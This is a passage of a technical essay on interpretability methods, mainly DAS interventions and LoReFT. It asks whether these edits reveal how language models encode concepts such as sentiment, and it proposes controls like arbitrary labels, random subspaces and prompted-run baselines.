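*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) takes a more quantitative approach, comparing the effect of a DAS direction with that of copying the entire hidden state at the same place (whole-state patching). Whole-state patching shows how large an effect the network produces by itself.

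In one of their examples, they gave Qwen2.5-0.5B the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is" and copied in activations from a negative version of the same review. They measured the change in the log odds of "terrible" over "great" as a share of T, the total effect of replacing the whole input. At the verb "cherished" in layer 10, copying the whole hidden state had an effect of 0.09 T, while copying only the part along the DAS direction had an effect of 0.86 T.

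To see how this is possible, let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient of the log odds with respect to the state. To first order, which means ignoring curvature, moving the state by v changes the log odds by w · v. If we split Δ into perpendicular parts p₁, p₂ and so on, then

w · Δ = w · p₁ + w · p₂ + …

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part's effect can exceed the total only if the other parts' effects sum to a negative number.

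Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w is roughly (0.924, 0.383), and the part of Δ along it is (0.854, 0.354), which has an effect of about 1.207. The rest of Δ is (0.146, −0.354), with an effect of −0.207. Copying only the first part raises the log odds partly by moving the state 0.354 along the second coordinate, where the two inputs don't differ.

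If w is (0, 1) instead, copying the whole state has no effect, while copying only the part along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is the dormant pathway again, with Δ pointing along a disconnected direction and w along a dormant one. It is the extreme case of a more general pattern in which copying part of the state has a larger effect than copying all of it.

When all pairs of inputs share the same w up to scale, the largest effect of any single direction, divided by the effect of the whole state, is

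½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between w and the average change in the state. At the last hidden state before the output, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7° on tasks with two possible answers, for which the formula gives about 3.3. DAS with its usual cross-entropy loss got much of the way there. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model, whereas copying the whole state at that point always gives exactly T.

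They then mapped the residual streams of six models with up to about a billion parameters, on 78 tasks. The DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in input could reach. The median excess at those sites was only 0.14 T, so the gap at the verb in the movie review is unusually large. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or combined with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were also small, with a median of 0.04 T.

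One possible explanation for DAS's larger effect is that copying the whole state also brings in some other feature that pushes the answer back. To test this at the last hidden state, Tanyel and Ayvaz used pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. DAS still had a larger effect than copying the whole state in all 84 combinations of model and task.

A direction can be right even if editing it has a larger effect than editing the whole state. In GPT-2's residual stream, editing the learned direction for name order reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state, yet there is good evidence that the model uses something close to that direction. The excess only shows that some of the measured effect goes beyond what the network does when the input really changes.

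### The role of attention

Much of the excess inside the network came from changes in attention weights. An attention head computes a score from the hidden state at "cherished", and the weight that the last word gives to "cherished" depends on that score. Changing the verb from positive to negative may barely affect the score. But a learned direction can include whatever the head uses to compute it, so the last word takes far more information from the verb than it normally would.

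Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by holding all later attention weights at their values from the unedited run. At the verb, the effect of DAS dropped from 0.86 T to 0.09 T. Across all sites, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the total excess, while copying whole states kept 90% of its effect. So a large part of what DAS added came from making the model attend more to some places than it otherwise would have.

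### What the training loss asks for

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the probability of the target answer rises, even after the effect has exceeded that of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore changed only the loss in DAS, using a squared error that penalised any departure from T. At the last hidden state, this brought the effect to within a median of 3.0% of T.

Aiming at T didn't solve the problem inside the network, because a single site usually produces only a small part of the total effect. The median excess over all sites was 0.09 T, only slightly less than the 0.11 T with cross-entropy. Aiming at the effect of the whole state at the same site removed most of the excess.

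That last result partly follows from the method, since training for a particular effect should find a direction that has it, if one exists. But it shows that the same site has directions with very different effects, and that the loss determines which one DAS finds. Even an untrained direction can have a larger effect than the whole state. Outside the name task, the direction halfway between the average change in state and the average gradient had 2.11 times the effect of the whole state, summed over all sites.

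Another approach is to match a whole probability distribution. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Bao and colleagues argued in 2026 that losses which maximise probability make steering prone to overfitting, and proposed a version of DAS called CDAS. CDAS trains the same kind of swap to minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-word probabilities and those from the source run. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so unlike cross-entropy, it penalises an edit that makes the model more confident than it was on the source input.

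CDAS worked well at the last hidden state, where its median effect was between 0.91 T and 1.06 T in each model. It helped much less inside the network. At 4,630 sites, copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, but CDAS still changed the output at 3,720 of them, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy. Matching the right output prevents an edit from overshooting, but it doesn't require the edit to work through a pathway the model uses.

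### From DAS to ReFT

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS and mention ReFT only as an example of training an intervention to produce an output. Extending their results to ReFT is an inference, though there are good reasons to make it.

LoReFT also uses cross-entropy on the right answer, and it has more freedom than DAS. A DAS swap can't move a state further than the real difference between two inputs. LoReFT has no source run, so it has no such limit. If w is now the gradient of the right answer's log probability, a LoReFT edit changes that log probability, to first order, by

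(Rw) · (Wh + b − Rh)

For a single prompt, training can make this expression positive by choosing suitable W and b, as long as Rw isn't zero. The expression doesn't depend on whether the model's states ever vary along R in ordinary runs, so we should expect LoReFT to use dormant directions at least as readily as DAS does.

The lack of a source run also makes the problem harder to measure. In DAS, a real input determines how large the effect should be. A LoReFT edit that improves commonsense answers has no second prompt whose effect it should reproduce, so we can't calculate an excess in the same way. A distribution-matching version of ReFT would need another target, such as the model's probabilities when its prompt contains worked examples.

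ReFT may be less vulnerable because it edits the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS there because every earlier contribution at that position has to pass through it. They also found no direction there that all later components of GPT-2 ignore. But the sites in *Whose Effect Is It?* were in the residual stream too, so editing there reduces the risk without removing it.

The results on attention may not carry over to ReFT either. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a 2026 finding by Cheng and colleagues that freezing attention scores reduced the performance of vectors that steer a model's refusals by only 8.83%. These vectors seem to work mostly by changing the information that attention carries rather than where the model attends. ReFT's constant edits resemble steering vectors more than swaps, so they might work the same way.

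A new pathway would also be less of a problem for the selection view than for the encoding view. The edit could trigger an existing ability through a direction that the model never uses to trigger it. The benchmark score would then reflect a real ability, but the learned subspace would be very weak evidence of how the model normally represents the task.

### States outside the model's normal range

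Edits can activate dormant pathways by producing hidden states unlike any the model produces on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies how often interventions produce such states and when they matter.

Even swapping coordinates between two real states can produce an unrealistic one. Suppose a model's states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the origin. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on real models: adding a difference between average states, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS. All three shifted the states away from their natural distribution.

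Some of these departures are harmless. If the next step multiplies the state h by a matrix M, and Mv = 0, then M(h + v) = Mh, so adding v doesn't change the result, however unusual the new state is. Similarly, later layers may respond only to the sign of a coordinate. Changing that coordinate from 2 to 7 could then produce a state the model has never had without affecting the answer.

Other departures from natural states produce the expected answer through the wrong pathway. Grant and colleagues built a small network that adds up the activity of three units and answers "A" if the total is positive. One unit is inactive on every natural input. They took the average difference between the states for "A" and "B" and added it to two "B" states. Both answers changed to "A", but in one case the only active unit was the normally inactive one. In the other, the change went through a unit that some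 natural "A" inputs also use. The same vector can therefore work through an ordinary pathway on one input and through a pathway that natural inputs never use on another.

A departure may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a signal from the context normally has to exceed 1 before the model answers "C", but after the edit 0.75 was enough. Tests with weaker signals would not have revealed this change. Similarly, a ReFT edit might do well on every benchmark question and still change the model's behavior on other kinds of prompts.

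Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the DAS loss to keep edited states closer to natural ones. For each swap, they penalised the distance between the edited state and the average of natural states that already had the intended variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the edited states closer to the natural distribution without making DAS less accurate. In a synthetic task, they trained the search using only a version of the penalty, and it found directions that transferred better to new classes than those from ordinary DAS. Larger distances from the natural states were also correlated with worse transfer.

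They caution that smaller departures reduce the risk of hidden pathways but can't rule them out. The DAS results support this, since DAS swaps are never larger than the real difference between two states but still change the output at sites where swapping the whole state doesn't.

LoReFT can't adopt this penalty directly, because its training data doesn't specify which natural states an edited state should resemble. Whether it needs such a penalty depends on what we want to claim, as Grant and colleagues emphasise for interventions in general. Unnatural states don't matter if we claim only that LoReFT improves accuracy on a benchmark, but they matter a lot if we claim that the model encodes the task in the subspace LoReFT found.

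## Which controls would make adaptation evidence about encoding?

To learn about encoding from LoReFT's success, researchers need further results that would probably differ depending on whether the encoding view or the optimisation view is right. The earlier formula multiplies the odds by a result's likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the encoding view divided by its probability under the optimisation view.

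Suppose, with all probabilities here invented for illustration, that LoReFT's benchmark success had a probability of 0.95 on the encoding view and 0.90 on the optimisation view. That success would multiply the odds in favour of the encoding view by only about 1.06. Now suppose researchers predict that a learned subspace will beat random subspaces by a stated margin, and that this result has a probability of 0.7 on the encoding view and 0.2 on the optimisation view. If the prediction comes true, it multiplies the odds by 3.5.

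If the two results are independent under each view, together they multiply the odds by about 3.7, which raises a probability of 50% to 79%. That is slightly too high, because an edit that clearly beats random subspaces will nearly always have a good benchmark score anyway, so the score adds no evidence and the factor stays at 3.5.

Researchers have to make the prediction before the experiment. If they can choose afterwards from ten independent comparisons with these probabilities, at least one will look favorable 89% of the time even if the optimisation view is right, and the factor drops to about 1.1. The prediction also has to be able to fail. With the same probabilities, finding no advantage over random subspaces would divide the odds by about 2.7.

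These are the controls that seem most useful for ReFT:

| Control | What stays the same | Rival view it tests | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary labels | Model, prompts, size of edit | Optimisation: would the edit fit anything? | Whether the model encodes the real labels linearly |
| Randomly initialised network | Architecture, data, size of edit | Optimisation: does the edit need pretraining? | What pretraining contributed |
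| Frozen random subspaces of several ranks | Model, data, loss, location | Optimisation: would most subspaces do? | What the learned subspace means |
| Edit values within the natural range | Model, data, form of edit | Optimisation: does the edit need abnormal values? | Whether it uses an ordinary pathway |
| Instructions or examples in the prompt | Model, test questions | Selection: could the model already do this? | Whether prompt and edit work the same way |
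| Interchange tests on the learned subspace | Model, subspace | Both: does the subspace carry the property on real inputs? | Whether the model normally uses it for the task |

### Arbitrary labels

Researchers who train probes faced this problem before ReFT existed, because a probe may learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the hidden state. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using hidden states from ELMo, an older, non-transformer language model.

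For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared. If "cat" drew label 12, every "cat" in the corpus had label 12. They drew the labels with roughly the same frequencies as the real ones. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
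| One hidden layer, default settings | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, made much smaller | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the non-linear probe with default settings did almost as well on an arbitrary one. Limiting that probe's size increased its selectivity (the gap between the two accuracies). Dropout, a common way to prevent overfitting, didn't do so reliably. This is mildly encouraging for LoReFT, which is both linear and low-rank. However, the linear probe still got 71.2% of the arbitrary labels right, so a simple form doesn't guarantee high selectivity.

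The control labels depend on the word, so a probe can predict them correctly in sentences it has never seen. This control is therefore stricter than the 256-pair codebook, where an edit could only memorize its training pairs. If a ReFT edit learned an arbitrary rule and applied it correctly to new prompts, that would weaken the argument from generalisation, which is the best argument for the encoding view.

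One problem with control tasks is that they differ from real tasks in more than whether their labels are meaningful. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer. The word "love" always has the same label in the control task, whereas in real text it can be a noun or a verb, depending on the context.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a problem more relevant to ReFT. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on arbitrary labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it would be the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on arbitrary labels must come entirely from the probe. If a model makes each word's identity easy to read, it will help with any rule based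 on words, including an arbitrary one. Subtracting the score on arbitrary labels may then remove some of what the model contributed.

An alternative is to measure how much information is needed to describe the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This measure counts the probe's complexity as well as its errors. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), probes of this kind don't need the tuning that selectivity requires. A rough equivalent for ReFT would be to plot the score against the number of training examples, for both real and arbitrary labels. LoReFT's good instruction-following results with 1,000 examples would be more informative alongside such a curve.

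Designing the control around a particular shortcut also helps. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For a ReFT edit trained on reviews, the shortcut to control for might be review length.

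### Control tasks for interventions

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) adapted control tasks to interventions on hidden states. Its benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks, such as continuing "John walked because" with "he" and "Jane walked because" with "she". Each method picks one direction in the hidden states, and the experimenters swap the coordinate along it between two such sentences. The score is how far the swap moves the log odds from a sentence's own answer towards the other sentence's. The control version replaces the target "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give".

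These are the average scores for DAS and whole-state patching on five of the nine Pythia models, with the selectivity of a linear probe's direction for comparison:

| Model | DAS effect | Whole-state effect | DAS selectivity | Whole-state selectivity | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.40 | 1.84 | 1.58 | 1.38 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.77 | 2.86 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.45 | 4.20 |
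| 1.4B | 9.58 | 4.11 | 2.99 | 4.40 | 4.08 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 4.20 | 2.48 | 4.36 | 3.79 |

DAS had by far the largest effect in every model, but in the larger models it was the least selective of the three. In the 6.9B model, its effect was 9.95 and its selectivity was 2.48, which implies that at least three-quarters of the effect remained at DAS's best sites when the answers were arbitrary. Selectivity can exceed the effect because a swap sometimes moves the arbitrary answers slightly the wrong way.

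The problem is especially clear in a task where the model should prefer "ever" after "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has", but "never" if the sentence begins with "The" instead. In the 6.9B model, DAS had a larger effect on this task than whole-state patching (14.01 versus 6.02) but much lower selectivity (0.73 versus 6.31).

DAS had higher average selectivity than whole-state patching at three of the nine model sizes, all 70M or smaller. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used the median of the task-by-task ratios and found DAS ahead at only two sizes, 14M and 31M. They also report that the released code passes the base and source token positions in the wrong order, which matters on 19 of the 29 tasks, so small differences in the table may disappear once the code is corrected. DAS's larger effect remained when they corrected the code and re-ran five of the sizes.

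*ReFT* cites CausalGym among the evidence that DAS can effectively localise concepts. CausalGym ranks DAS highest by causal effect, but Arora and colleagues attribute much of that advantage to DAS having access to the model's outputs during training. LoReFT has the same access, and it also learns the values it writes.

However, low selectivity here isn't evidence against a clean encoding. The control changes the answers but keeps the two groups of sentences intact, so the subject's gender still determines whether the target is "dog" or "give". If the model has a clean gender direction, DAS can use it in the control task too. The control tests the link between gender and the answer, because no ordinary pathway should lead from a female subject to "give". A ReFT study would need a control that also breaks up the groups, so that gender no longer determines the target.

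### Untrained and out-of-domain networks

If an edit works almost as well in a network with random weights, its success can't depend on anything learned in pretraining. Hewitt and Liang ran this comparison for probes by putting an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe labelled 96.3% of words correctly from the untrained network and 96.6% from ELMo's second trained layer, so the trained layer added almost nothing when judged by accuracy alone.

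The selectivity scores were further apart, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words. Random layers mix the word vectors but don't erase the differences between them, so a probe can still recover many words and learn their usual labels.

Interventions can also work in untrained networks. Arora and colleagues found that DAS had effects in Pythia-1B at every stage of training they tested, including just after initialization. Sutter and colleagues used non-linear maps and got perfect scores from untrained models. An untrained network still produces different hidden states for different inputs, and its output changes when those states change, so a trained search can find a direction that connects differences in the input to changes in the output.

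However, the sites where DAS worked changed with training. On a task like the "ever" example but with "any", the auxiliary verb became important in the middle layers by step 2,000, and so did the word "that" by step 3,000. The pattern of effects across layers and words may therefore reveal more about what the model learned than the presence of an effect. A ReFT study could train the same edit at each layer and checkpoint to look for a similar pattern.

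Another approach uses a network trained in an unrelated domain. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) froze the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2, which had learned from text, and trained only the input and output layers, the position embeddings and the scaling parameters between layers. On numerical computation, image classification and protein-fold prediction, the resulting model performed comparably to a transformer trained entirely from scratch.

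GPT-2 is very unlikely to have already encoded types of protein fold along convenient directions. So a frozen network can adapt well to a task whose concepts it never learned, as the optimisation view predicts. The comparison with LoReFT is loose, though, because LoReFT keeps the original input layer, whereas here a new input layer can turn images or proteins into whatever kind of vector GPT-2 handles best. The paper's interpretation is that language pretraining may produce attention layers that are useful for computation in general. Pretraining would then help with the task without having encoded it.

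*Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) constructs an extreme theoretical case, a fixed transformer that can imitate other transformers when given a description of them through its input embedding layer. All the task-specific information is then in the replaceable embedding layer, and the frozen part works like a general-purpose computer.

A random-network control is much more informative if the edit succeeds, because success would count against the encoding view. Failure would show only that pretraining matters, which the selection view also predicts and which is compatible with a sensible version of the optimisation view. Random networks may also be hard to steer for reasons unrelated to encoding, such as hidden states of an unsuitable size. Checkpoints from partway through training would make a better comparison, because they have the same architecture and already produce some language.

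### Random subspaces, natural values and interchange tests

A fair test with a frozen random R would need high ranks, which add parameters. With R frozen, a rank-r edit has r(d + 1) trained parameters, so a rank-64 edit has about 32 times as many as an ordinary rank-1 edit.

A cleaner test keeps the edit at rank 1 and restricts the directions available to training:

R = uᵀP

P is a frozen random matrix with k orthonormal rows, and u is a trained unit vector with k entries. When k = 1, the direction is fixed apart from its sign. When k = d, this is ordinary rank-1 LoReFT. Increasing k shows how large a random subspace has to be before it contains a good direction.

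If 20 random dimensions are enough, good directions are very common. If the score stays low until k is close to d, good directions are rare, but they aren't necessarily meaningful. A rare direction could just be the one that most directly raises the probability of the answer "great". Small random subspaces need longer edits, so researchers should report the edit length with each score.

A simpler control is to limit the edit to natural values. Researchers would record the coordinate Rh on ordinary text and clamp the written value, Wh + b, to a range such as the 1st to 99th percentile of the recorded values. If the score then collapsed, that would mean the edit had relied on values the model rarely or never produces.

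Surviving the cap would be weaker evidence, because the misleading swap in the three-number network also used only coordinates from real inputs. A stricter test would measure how far the whole edited state lies from natural states.

The control that most directly tests the encoding view's claim keeps R and discards W and b. Researchers would use R for interchange interventions between real inputs, without further training. If R carries sentiment, replacing a negative review's coordinate in R with a positive review's should make the model's answer more positive, even in prompts unlike those used to train the edit. W and b can't contribute to this effect, and R wasn't trained to produce it.

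A swap could succeed even if it combines two unrelated directions, so it needs to be compared with patching the whole state at the same site. A failed swap is also ambiguous, because W may use sentiment information that lies outside R.

For a rank-1 edit, the correlation between Wh and Rh over many inputs helps to separate these cases. A high correlation suggests that the edit mostly rescales something already present along R, and a correlation near zero suggests that it carries information from one direction to another. (With the improved initialization, W starts equal to R, so the correlation starts at 1, and only a fall from there would be informative.)

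### A study of sentiment

Sentiment is a good test case because a trained edit could succeed under any of the three views. Pythia-1.4B is a convenient model, with hidden states of 2,048 numbers and public checkpoints from throughout its training. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Tigges and colleagues trained a single DAS direction for sentiment in this model and swapped it at every position in a layer. The swap had 109.8% of the effect of swapping the layer's entire states, compared with 71.1% for a direction from logistic regression. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the code and got 114.7% for the DAS direction, with an uncertainty range of 85.0% to 137.4%. These results already give the encoding view some support, which leaves the question of what a ReFT experiment would add.

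The study could use 500 films with ten training reviews each, five positive and five negative. Each prompt would contain a review and end with "Conclusion: [film title] is", and the model would have to answer "great" or "terrible". A rank-1 LoReFT edit, with 4,097 trained parameters, would act at one middle layer on the last token of the prompt. The test set would contain one new positive and one new negative review of each film, or 1,000 reviews in total.

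For the arbitrary-label control, researchers would toss a coin for each film. If it came up heads, every review of that film would be labeled "great", whatever the reviewer thought. The prompts, answer words and size of the edit would match the real task exactly, and the edit could still apply the rule to new reviews of the same films. The coin tosses carry 500 bits, and at the rate measured in the codebook test, 4,097 parameters could store about 3,000 bits, so the edit shouldn't fail just because it is too small.

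The researchers should fix a threshold in advance, such as five percentage points. With 1,000 test reviews and accuracy around 85%, the standard error is about 1.1 points for one score and at most about 1.6 for the difference between two, so a five-point gap is unlikely to be noise. They should also repeat training from several random starts, and record log odds as well as accuracy. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 322 sites where DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching even though both methods got every test pair right, so accuracy couldn't show the difference.

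The three views make these predictions:

| Test | Encoding view | Optimisation view | Selection view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edit | Beats the unedited model | Beats the unedited model | Beats the unedited model |
| Coin-toss labels for films | Much worse than sentiment | Close to sentiment | Much worse than sentiment |
| Same edit in the untrained checkpoint | Much worse than in the trained model | Close to the trained model | Much worse than in the trained model |
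| Direction confined to 64 random dimensions | At least 5 points worse | Within 5 points | Depends on how many directions trigger the ability |
| Written value capped at the natural range | Small loss | Large loss | No firm prediction |
| Sixteen worked examples in the prompt, no edit | No firm prediction | Well below the edit | Close to the edit |
| Swapping the coordinate along R between reviews | Answer follows the source review | Little effect | Little effect |

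These predictions come from simple versions of the views. For example, an advocate of the optimisation view could accept that pretraining matters and so expect the edit to do badly in the untrained checkpoint. This test would then be unable to distinguish their view from the encoding view.

The researchers should also compare the edit on the untrained checkpoint with a classifier that only counts words. Even random attention layers pass a mixture of earlier word vectors to the last token, and a linear function of that mixture may detect words like "superb" and "dull". They could also add reviews in which word order matters, such as "not good at all, unlike the sequel".

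Swapping the coordinate along R between a positive and a negative review is the best test for separating the encoding view from the selection view. If the edit only makes the model judge the review, R carries a signal about the task, which should be the same for both reviews, so the swap would change very little. If R carries the verdict on the film, the answer should follow the review that supplied the coordinate.

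Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the encoding, selection and optimisation views each start with a probability of one third. We then find that sentiment is much easier to learn than the coin-toss labels, a result with a probability of 0.8 on the encoding and selection views and 0.3 on the optimisation view. The optimisation view falls to 16%, and the other two rise to 42% each. Next, we find that swapping along R works, a result with a probability of 0.7 on the encoding view and 0.2 on the other two. The encoding view rises to 72%, while selection falls to 21% and optimisation to 8%.

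This calculation assumes that the views are mutually exclusive and that the results are independent given each view, and neither assumption is quite true. An edit can trigger an existing ability and also depend on a linear encoding of sentiment, so it would be better to read each percentage as the chance that a view is the main explanation for this edit. The tests with random dimensions and with capped values also overlap, because a direction confined to a small subspace usually needs larger values, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would count some of the same evidence twice.

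### Using a prompted run as the reference

None of these controls shows how large an effect to expect at the site being edited. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that arbitrary labels adjust for a whole task and an untrained model adjusts for a whole network, but the effect the trained model can produce varies by site. For swaps, they recommend reporting each learned effect alongside the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. This comparison isn't available for LoReFT, which has no source input to supply that state.

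One proposal is to take the state from a run whose prompt specifies the task:

1. Run the model on a review with an instruction and worked examples in front of it, and save the hidden state at the site that LoReFT edits.
2. Run it on the review alone, and replace the hidden state at that site with the saved one.
3. Measure how much this raises the log odds of the right answer, and compare it with the effect of the LoReFT edit.

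Hendel and colleagues have already copied states from prompts with examples into prompts without them, but using the result as a standard of comparison for ReFT is a suggestion that would need testing.

If the prompted state raised the log odds by 1.2 and the edit raised them by 3.0, the edit would have 2.5 times the effect of prompting at that site. The extra 1.8 might be useful in practice, but it would be poor evidence about how the model does the task without the edit. If the prompted state had no effect and the edit had a large one, researchers shouldn't conclude that the model normally uses that site for the task. Tanyel and Ayvaz give the same advice about swaps.

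If the prompted run uses the same review as the plain run, the saved state may already contain the verdict. A state saved from an unrelated review can help only by conveying what the task is. Running both versions would show how much of the reference effect comes from the task and how much from the answer.

The main practical difficulty is that a prompt spreads information over many tokens. Copying only the last token's state may therefore understate what the model does with the prompt, so an edit could exceed this reference without doing anything unusual. Copying every state in a layer would avoid the problem, but the two prompts would need the same length and matching positions. Padding the plain prompt with irrelevant text to equalize the lengths might work, though that text could also affect the answer.

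The reference also depends on the prompt. A badly worded instruction would make almost any edit look excessive, so researchers should try several prompts and choose among them with separate validation data. An edit that teaches the model something new should also exceed the prompted run, so a large ratio can't show whether the edit did that or activated a dormant pathway.

An edit that matches the reference exactly could still reach the same answer in a different way. To compare how the edit and the prompt change the state, researchers could average the difference between the prompted and plain states and measure what share of its squared length lies along R. In Pythia-1.4B, the share along a random direction would be about 1/2,048. A much larger share along R would suggest that the edit moves the state partly as the prompt does. A small share would be hard to interpret, because adding instructions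 and examples also changes the state in ways unrelated to sentiment.
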